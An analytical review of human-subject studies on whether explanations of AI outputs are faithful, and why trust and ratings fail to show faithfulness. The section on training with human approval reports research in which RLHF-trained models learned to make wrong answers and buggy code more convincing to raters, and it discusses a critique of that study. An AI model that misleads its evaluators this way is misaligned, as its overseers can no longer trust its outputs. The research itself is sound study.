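A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these probabilities are often a good guide to whether an answer is correct. If the model's explanations sound more confident when the probability is higher, they will tend to be more convincing when the answer is correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The three models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but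 the readers' estimates scored only about 0.6. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models open them with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers gave much lower estimates when the model sounded unsure. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's actual probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A matching phrase is accurate about the model's confidence, but it doesn't make the reasons that follow it faithful.

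Those reasons did not help readers much either. Across the whole experiment, where the phrases did not depend on the model's probability, readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave the answer and the model's stated confidence. The longer explanations did, however, make readers more confident.

Even the matching phrases did not help people answer multiple-choice questions more accurately. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

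Models also hedge without being told to, but their hedges are not very informative. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five recent models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording as a whole scored 0.56 on the same scale. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) likewise found that incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could".

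Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones for nearly all the models it tested. The first study used explanations of about a hundred words or fewer, while the second used whole responses from reasoning models. But if both patterns hold for the same text, readers who take length as a sign of care will tend to trust wrong answers more.

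### Training on human approval

Checkable content, visible errors and honest hedges all help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Training on human approval can make this harder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. The first model can score well by giving correct answers or by giving answers that only sound correct.

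*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

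The training seems to have removed the clues people rely on. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

But the story task had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model predicting the ratings never received the stories, so it could not reward correct answers. The code also cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. With so much of the story missing, a model can do little except guess and argue well. Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the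 task with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the study with people, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues' participants did accept more wrong answers, so this training can have that effect when approval cannot track correctness. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training does the same. The rerun suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether raters can check the answers, because a model can gain more by being right when they can.

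Choosing between explanation methods by user ratings offers no such opportunity, because changing how an existing classifier is explained does not change its answers. In two of the invented cases from the earlier accuracy table, the classifier is right 80 percent of the time. Users accept 90 percent of its answers with the merely persuasive explanation, but only 78 percent with the random heat map, which makes wrong answers look suspicious. If a company chose the persuasive explanation because users accepted more answers with it, they would make the right decision 74 percent of the time instead of 86 percent.

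## Experiments with explanations that do not describe the model

If only faithful explanations helped people do better, replacing them with explanations unrelated to the model would remove the benefit. Several teams have tested this using text from another model, arguments written by people, heat maps from the wrong network, random blobs of color, and explanations borrowed from other cases. In most of their experiments, the substitutes worked about as well as the originals, although in some the originals had not helped either.

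### Text from another model

Palod and colleagues designed their exam study for people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer. They recruited high school graduates, gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment of DeepSeek R1's answers. In addition to the four groups already described, a fifth group saw a summary of R1's reasoning trace written by GPT-4o mini.

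DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments from the problem and R1's answer, without access to R1's trace. For the one-sided version, V3 had instructions to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Such arguments can be accurate about the problem, but any accurate description of how R1 reached its answer would be a coincidence.

The trace and the two-sided arguments both raised accuracy from 53.8 to 60.4 percent, and the accuracy formula separates each gain into the parts due to right and wrong answers. (The acceptance rates imply a starting point of 53.1 percent, the figure in the paper's appendix.) With the trace, greater acceptance of right answers added 7.3 points, and a tiny change in acceptance of wrong answers added 0.1. With the two-sided arguments, the changes in acceptance of right and wrong answers each added about 3.7 points.

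These differences are less certain than they appear. Palod and colleagues tested each group only against the group with two-sided arguments, so they never tested the trace against no explanation. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between problems, people were more accurate with the two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But the raw difference between the two percentages is 7.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The trace's lead over no explanation is about the same size and comes from a similar number of judgments, so it is about as uncertain. The only statistically significant difference in acceptance rates was that people accepted wrong answers more often with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided ones (p = 0.017).

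People's ratings of whether the text helped them understand R1 differ more clearly. The one-sided argument scored highest (83.0 percent), followed by the two-sided arguments (72.4 percent), the summary (64.0 percent) and the trace (56.5 percent). The two-sided arguments differed significantly from each of the other three. Raw traces are long and repetitive, which probably lowered their rating. But the summary had the same 250-word limit as the one-sided argument and scored 19 points lower, so length is unlikely to be the whole reason.

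People who felt they understood R1 did not judge its answers more accurately. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer. The comparison therefore can't show that feeling informed made people less careful.

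R1 produced the answers in that study, but the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had no model to explain. The researchers told 308 people that they were seeing responses from an AI called Theta, which did not exist. They chose 12 questions with two possible answers that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong one, and presented the text as Theta's explanations. Half of the answers that each participant saw were wrong.

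Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with 67.2 percent of Theta's right answers and 78.2 percent of its wrong ones. The questions were hard partly because the wrong answers sounded more likely. With an explanation, people agreed with 78.2 percent of the right answers and 82.8 percent of the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. If Theta had been right 80 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 58.1 to 66.0 percent. A researcher could easily report that increase as a success for explanations, even though these explanations did not describe any model's reasoning.

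Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. But the text did contain some clues to correctness. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it did not. Jacovi and Goldberg's third premise requires this kind of clue, yet the explanations were produced without an answer key and had no model to describe.

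The researchers had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had arrived at its answers. Some got this impression from step-by-step solutions to math questions, and others from cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. Another participant who shared their view said that ChatGPT's explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer".

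### Arguments and highlights written by people

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) took the substitute explanations from people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions.

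For the reviews, some participants saw highlights from LIME, a post-hoc method that makes many small changes to an input and estimates from the model's responses how much each word matters. Others saw phrases that a researcher had picked as convincing evidence for each verdict. Both displays marked evidence for the AI's verdict and, when the AI's confidence was low, for the opposite verdict too. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of highlights for either beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). A larger share of participants found the highlights useful when the researcher had picked them (53 versus 38 percent for beer reviews, and 50 versus 40 percent for book reviews).

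This result is weaker evidence against faithful explanations than it looks, because LIME's highlights had not helped either, so replacing them with a less faithful explanation should make little difference. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence score to everyone who saw its recommendations, and no explanation significantly improved on the score alone. With beer reviews, for example, people were right 89 percent of the time with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88 percent of the time when they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's verdict.

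Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers prepared them by hand. The researcher shortened a preparation book's explanation of each correct answer and wrote a supporting argument for every incorrect option. Participants then read the argument for whichever option the AI recommended. Neither the book nor the researcher had any part in the AI's choices, so the arguments could not explain why the AI made them.

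These arguments still changed people's answers. On LSAT questions and beer reviews, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. On book reviews, however, explanations of the AI's verdict made people about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

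*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit on LSAT questions. People scored 48.5 percent with an AI's prediction alone, 55.5 percent with explanations from experts and 72.5 percent with explanations from a language model. The AI was right 60 percent of the time, so people could not have reached 72.5 percent just by agreeing with it more often. They probably learned something from the explanations' content, although they recovered from fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. They also rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, so ratings and performance can agree.

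But an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. A sound argument about the question helps even if the AI didn't use it, just as it would if it came from another model or a preparation book. The 24-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were faithful, though it is good evidence that they were informative about logic problems.

### When the AI is better than the people

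Bansal and colleagues selected their examples so carefully because of a pattern in earlier research. They listed studies in which people performed better with an AI's recommendations and explanations than without them. In every one, the AI would have performed better still if it had worked alone. These are some of their examples, with accuracy in the first four rows and average error in the last:

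| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In these conditions, persuasion can greatly improve people's accuracy without helping them understand the AI. In the first row, for example, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. If people could not tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, the accuracy formula gives 51.1 percent when they agree with about half of its verdicts at random, and 74.6 percent when they agree with 83 percent of them. The whole improvement could therefore come from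 people agreeing with the AI more often.

The calculation doesn't show that this happened. Some participants may have used the explanations to find mistakes, and others may have followed the AI's recommendation without looking at the explanation. The table doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares people who had an AI with people who had none. To find out what the explanation added, a study also needs a group that sees only the recommendation.

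### Heat maps from the wrong model

Chu, Roy and Andreas included such a group in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020). They asked 1,058 people, about 83 per group, to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most groups saw an AI's prediction before guessing. Three of those groups also saw a heat map, and the researchers told them how to read it and asked them to consider it.

Three groups saw predictions from the same accurate model, but with different heat maps as explanations. One group saw the model's real maps, which tended to mark the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose. Another group saw maps from a second model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs with backgrounds altered to be brighter for older people, so its maps often marked the background. The third group saw random maps, with blobs of color near the edge of the photograph.

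The table shows how far people's guesses were from the true age on average, and their ratings of how understandable and reasonable the heat maps seemed.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and real heat map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and other model's heat map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
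| Prediction and random heat map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a friendly AI character | 8.0 | |

The prediction helped, but none of the heat maps made a significant further difference. People did as well with the friendly character as with the real heat map, although the character's name and cartoon face gave no information about how the model worked.

Chu and colleagues also measured reliance, which they called trust, by how close people's guesses were to the AI's predictions. Reliance did not differ significantly between the heat maps, even on photographs where the AI was far off. Some participants noticed that the random maps marked the wrong places and discounted the AI's advice. Another noticed that the AI had located the face poorly, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This is sensible when people can partly check a prediction themselves,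 but it makes the heat map nearly irrelevant to the result.

The errors do fall in the order you would expect if more faithful maps helped a little. Chu and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference of one year, so their experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few months. The experiment also can't show that people benefit from unfaithful heat maps, because no heat map clearly helped. It is stronger evidence against relying on ratings. A researcher who tested only the random maps would have found that people rated them above the middle of the scale and guessed more accurately than people without an AI.

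### Placebo explanations

The random maps are placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the specific case. For example, a moderator might read that "this message was flagged because it met the criteria for flagging". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea to experiments by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative reasons for small inconveniences. They proposed that people think carefully about a reason's content only when something prompts them to. People may therefore be satisfied with an uninformative explanation even if they would notice a missing one.

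In a placebo control, one group receives real explanations and another receives placebos, which do not describe the model. If both groups improve equally, the benefit came from receiving an explanation, regardless of its content. If the group with real explanations improves more, the content mattered.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports an experiment in which people solved puzzles with help from an artificial agent. Some received explanations they could act on, and others received placebos. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how they rated the quality of the explanations, but people with the useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles. In this case, performance revealed a difference in content that did not appear in the questionnaire responses. However, the placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation,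 so the experiment does not show that explanations without content increase satisfaction.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made placebo explanations for a model that predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week. SHAP, a standard method, calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the numbers into short written explanations. The researchers then shuffled these explanations so that each placebo described a prediction for a different week.

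This experiment used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people. They read each prediction and estimated how far off it was, choosing one of four ranges. They were right 45.0 percent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 percent with the real explanation and 45.8 percent with a placebo. None of these differences was significant. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with a placebo.

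Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content, but the evidence is mixed. The real explanations raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the effect of the placebos just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Failing to find a difference between the two does not show that they were equal. The accuracy figures are also unstable. In another of their experiments, with the same task and the same kinds of information, the judges scored 39.2 percent with the real explanations. The 8.7-point gap between that score and 47.9 percent is larger than any of the differences between the real explanations, the placebos and no explanation.

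The real explanations also had little chance to help, because every judge already had the inputs, the SHAP values and figures for the model's average error. The explanations mostly restated these numbers in words. A person who could not interpret SHAP values might benefit from the restatement, or might be more easily swayed by its fluency. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be misled more than their judges were, but they did not run the experiment with people.

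Lukassen and colleagues also tested explanations of unreliable predictions. They gave the electricity model false figures for the household's recent consumption, too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain the resulting predictions. The judges recognized these predictions as unreliable 30.0 percent of the time without the explanation and 15.0 percent with it. Lukassen and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful to the SHAP values, so an accurate paraphrase of one explanation method's output seems to have made unreliable predictions harder to recognize.

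With the correct figures, the explanations made the judges slightly more likely to call a prediction reliable, 98.3 percent of the time instead of 95.0. If only one prediction in twenty were unreliable, those same rates would give an overall accuracy of 94.1 percent with the explanations and 91.8 percent without them. An evaluation on ordinary weeks would favor the explanations, even though they led the judges to miss half of the failures they would otherwise have caught.

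### Truth about the model and truth about the world

A placebo control can show that people benefit from an explanation's content and not just from being given an explanation. It does not show that the content describes the model accurately, because people can also benefit from accurate information about the world.

Consider again the classifier that flags messages because they name a religious group. If a message also contains a slur, a researcher could show moderators any of these highlights:

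| Highlighted words | Relevant to whether the message is offensive? | What the classifier relied on? |
|---|---|---|
| The slur | Yes | No |
| The group's name | No | Yes |
| Words chosen at random | No | No |

Moderators would probably make the best decisions with the slur highlighted. Comparing those highlights with the random placebo highlights would correctly show that their content helped, but they would still be unfaithful to the model. The faithful highlights, on the group's name, might help no more than the placebo. The puzzle experiment has the same limit, because an explanation can help someone solve a puzzle by giving correct information about the puzzle, even if it doesn't describe the model.

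An explanation borrowed from another prediction is usually wrong about the case as well as the model. For example, an explanation written for a January prediction might mention winter heating but be shown with a prediction for July. If people do worse with the borrowed explanation than with the real one, the mismatch may only have confused them. Comparing both groups with a group that gets no explanation helps to detect this, because it shows whether the real explanation raised performance or the borrowed one lowered it.

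A better control would keep the explanations equally true of the world and vary only whether they were true of the model. Suppose a message contains a slur and a threat, and two classifiers flag it, one because of the slur and the other because of the threat. The researcher could show moderators each classifier's flag with either the slur or the threat highlighted. Both highlights would mark something offensive, but only one would mark what the classifier relied on. If moderators did equally well with both, their performance would not depend on whether the highlights were faithful. But to set up this experiment, the researcher would first have to find out what each classifier relied on, and so would know which highlights were faithful before any moderator saw them.

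## Why trust does not show faithfulness

Studies of explanations often measure trust alongside or instead of task performance. If people trust a system more when they see an explanation, that does not show that the explanation is faithful. It would be good evidence if people could usually tell when an explanation misdescribed a model, and trusted the system less when it did. But the explanation is usually the only information users have about how the model works, so they have nothing to compare it with.

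### Trust in the model and trust in the explanation

A moderator who agrees with the statement "I trust the system's recommendation" expresses trust in the classifier. Trusting the highlights, by contrast, means believing that the highlighted words led to the flag. A moderator who believes the highlights and sees that they mark the name of a religious group has good reason to distrust the classifier. Another moderator may know from experience that the classifier is usually right and still think its highlights are useless.

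Only trust in the explanation concerns faithfulness, and researchers don't usually measure it. Trust in Automation, the ready-made questionnaire that Rong and colleagues found most often in their survey, measures people's trust in a computerized system. A researcher could ask moderators whether they believe the highlights, but the answers would measure only plausibility.

Measuring reliance doesn't solve the problem. Researchers commonly infer trust from how often people agree with the model's decisions, but a moderator may agree with a flag because the message looks offensive, without being influenced by the highlights.

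### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that people trust a model to do something in particular, such as classify messages correctly or avoid discriminating by race. They call this a contract. To count as trust, the person must also have something to lose if the model breaks the contract, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract.

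A person's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that the trust would change if the model became better or worse at keeping the contract. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be reliable.

A developer with a large budget may build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will often be trusting a good model. But if someone damaged the model and left the interface unchanged, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

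Jacovi and colleagues base an experiment on the definition. The researcher measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. By contrast, a study that compares trust with and without an explanation changes what people see but not the model.

A rise in trust in such a study could still be warranted, but that depends partly on whether the explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation will tend to reveal damage to the model, so people who see the damage can trust the model less, while an unfaithful one may look just as good after the damage as before. A researcher who infers faithfulness from the extra trust is therefore assuming what the inference is supposed to show.

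According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. Users can usually judge only whether the reasoning looks good, so a false explanation that matches their expectations will seem the same to them as a true one.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should raise trust in models that deserve it and lower trust in models that do not. Suppose a classifier flags messages because they name a religious group. A faithful explanation would highlight the group's name, which should lower moderators' trust in the classifier. An unfaithful one might highlight a nearby slur instead, giving moderators no reason to suspect a fault. A company that chose between these explanations by their trust ratings would probably choose the unfaithful one.

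### A bail classifier that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a classifier built to be objectionable, which predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts about a defendant such a classifier should and should not use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court, and objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It was right in 83 percent of test cases.

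The classifier was itself a short rule list, so people could read it. Lakkaraju and Bastani generated three other rule lists as explanations that each closely imitated the classifier's predictions. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of the four lists and how closely it matched the classifier. They were then asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and answered yes or no.

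| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Predictions matched | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the third explanation as when they saw its actual rules. This ratio is imprecise because each group had only about ten students. The 9.1 percent who trusted the classifier after seeing its actual rules was one person, and if one more student in that group had trusted it, the ratio would have fallen to about 5. But the difference between 9 and 88 percent is far too large to be due to chance, even in groups this small.

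The students explained their answers mostly by whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all of them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the second or third explanation still trusted the model.

Of the three explanations, the only one that revealed the use of race and gender earned by far the least trust. It was not entirely faithful either, since it also cited the two facts that the classifier ignored. The students responded reasonably to the rules they were shown, distrusting the classifier only when they could see what was wrong with it. Their trust therefore could not show whether the classifier used those rules.

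An explanation can leave out race and still match 98 percent of a model's predictions because other facts in the data are correlated with race, as in Rudin's discussion of COMPAS. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose each case has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are always equal. The classifier predicts 1 whenever *x*₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts 1 whenever *x*₁ is at least zero, so the two agree on every case. If *x*₂ is something the classifier should not use and *x*₁ is harmless, a reader of the explanation would not see the problem. To find it, someone would have to construct a case in which the two numbers differ.

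Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment shows that a method could mislead people without scoring badly on either trust or agreement with the model. It does not show how often ordinary methods mislead people, because Lakkaraju and Bastani chose the contents of these explanations to mislead. Technical knowledge may not protect people much. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

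The six remaining students could explore several explanations of the classifier, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that people need to choose what they find out about a model, not just accept the account they receive.

### Explanations that people trusted more

People can also put more trust in an explanation that makes them worse at catching mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. Sixty-five participants received an AI's recommendation with an explanation, which listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized for half of the plates and showed four plates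 the AI rated as similar for the other half.

Participants rated their trust in the AI higher with the ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5) than with the similar plates (3.44). They did about equally well with both when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the ingredient lists and 63 percent with the similar plates. The pictures could make a mistake easy to see. In one case, the plate held churros with chocolate, but the supposedly similar plates held sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

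Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI, so neither kind of explanation described a real model. Explanations still raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56, and raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI made its recommendation" from 3.67 to 3.84. The increase in reported understanding is small, but it could not have come from learning how a model worked. Neither could the much larger helpfulness ratings for the one-sided arguments in the exam study.

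In the same paper's second experiment, 183 people looked at the plates and explanations and predicted what the AI would decide. This time, people trusted the AI more with the similar plates (3.55) than with the ingredient lists (3.40). People's task had changed, but the explanations were almost the same in both experiments, so they had not become more or less faithful. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

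They suspect that effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, and they found the pictures easier to use. People who only have to judge the food can skip the explanation, and a list of ingredients may make the AI seem competent even if they haven't checked it. This account is speculative, but there is other evidence that people skip explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants spent little time on them surprisingly often. Someone who has barely read an explanation can still rate their trust in the system, but the rating can't depend much on whether the explanation is true.

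People may notice more when they can compare explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to write headlines. GPT-3.5 wrote headlines and explained them in various ways. The researchers had told it to make some of these explanations completely fake accounts of how it had chosen the headline.

When participants rated responses one at a time, most agreed that they trusted the assistant, and their trust did not differ significantly between any of the response types. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the fake explanations below the ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations when they can compare them with other explanations, but are poor at it otherwise. Most people who use a language model see only one response at a time.

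Even the ranking may be unrelated to faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning, and they acknowledge this as a key limitation. A language model explaining its choice of headline may make up a reason even when the prompt doesn't ask for a fake one. The instruction to give fake explanations may only have produced stranger reasons, in which case participants were ranking the explanations by plausibility.

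### Whether people notice unfaithful explanations

One experiment seems to support the inference from trust to faithfulness. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, gave people almost the same job as the moderator. Participants judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict. Some also saw four highlighted words. There were three classifiers, which were right 97, 76 and 3 percent of the time. (The researchers had trained the last one on reversed labels, so it was nearly always wrong.)

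The highlights were either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words chosen at random. To check that these differed in faithfulness, Papenmeier and colleagues kept only the highlighted words in each tweet and ran the classifier again. With the four most important words, each classifier gave its original answer at least 97 percent of the time. With four random words, it did so 72 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the classifier.

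The table shows average trust scores from a 19-item questionnaire, based on 286 valid participants divided among the nine conditions.

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With the middle classifier, random highlights significantly lowered trust and faithful ones did not. Trust would be useful evidence of faithfulness if this pattern always held, but it did not hold with the best or worst classifier. With the best, both kinds of highlights lowered trust by the same amount, and with the worst, neither made a difference.

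The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Papenmeier and colleagues had in effect run the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues later proposed, though they compared different groups instead of measuring the same people twice. When they made the model worse, trust fell. So much of people's trust in these classifiers was warranted, and faithful highlights did not persuade them to trust a terrible one. But the task made a bad classifier easy to spot, because people had already judged the same tweets themselves and could see when the classifier disagreed.

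People's behavior was harder to interpret. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a correct judgment to follow the classifier's wrong verdict. With the best classifier, people did this in 36 percent of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17 percent when they saw random ones and 6 percent when they saw none. So the group that saw no highlights, which reported the most trust, was the least likely to switch to a wrong verdict. But these percentages are rough because each person had only about one opportunity to do so with the best classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

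Participants may have trusted the middle classifier less because they noticed that its explanations were unfaithful, or only because the highlighted words made no sense. Random highlighting often marks words such as "the" and "at", which look like poor reasons for any verdict. A participant could react to that without knowing anything about the classifier. To separate these two causes, a researcher would need highlights that looked sensible but were unfaithful. For example, they could highlight the slur in a message that the classifier had flagged because of a group's name. Papenmeier and colleagues left that test to future research.

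Nonsensical highlights are also ambiguous. If "the" and "at" appear in red, the classifier may depend on those words, in which case the explanation is faithful and the classifier is bad. Or the classifier may be fine and the highlights wrong. People may trust the system less in either case, so even a reliable drop in trust would not show whether the classifier or the explanation had failed.

Participants also rated how predictable each classifier was. Without highlights, the best one averaged 3.2 and the worst 2.1, even though the two were equally predictable. The worst was the same kind of network trained on reversed labels, and it nearly always gave the opposite answer to the best. People seem to have rated a classifier as predictable when they thought it was right, and they may judge explanations in the same way.

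In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call bogus explanations. Participants judged whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none, which is evidence against the worry that any plausible explanation will make people more compliant.

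Spillner and colleagues compared the bogus explanations with no explanation, not with faithful ones, so their result doesn't show that people sensed the explanations were bogus. Faithful explanations might have had the same effect, as faithful highlights lowered reported trust in the best classifier in the tweet experiment. Spillner and colleagues also found that people leaned toward their own intuitions about the songs. An explanation, true or false, may have given them something specific to disagree with.

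### Trust and agreement

More recent evidence suggests that people's trust depends heavily on whether they agree with the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and a reasoning text supporting that verdict. Some of the texts were sound. In others, the researchers had left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

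| Reasoning text | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82), and people who reported errors tended to trust it less (−0.45). The order of the questions may explain part of the second correlation, since someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to give a low trust rating. The correlations also don't show whether people overlooked errors because they agreed with the verdict, or agreed because they had overlooked the errors.

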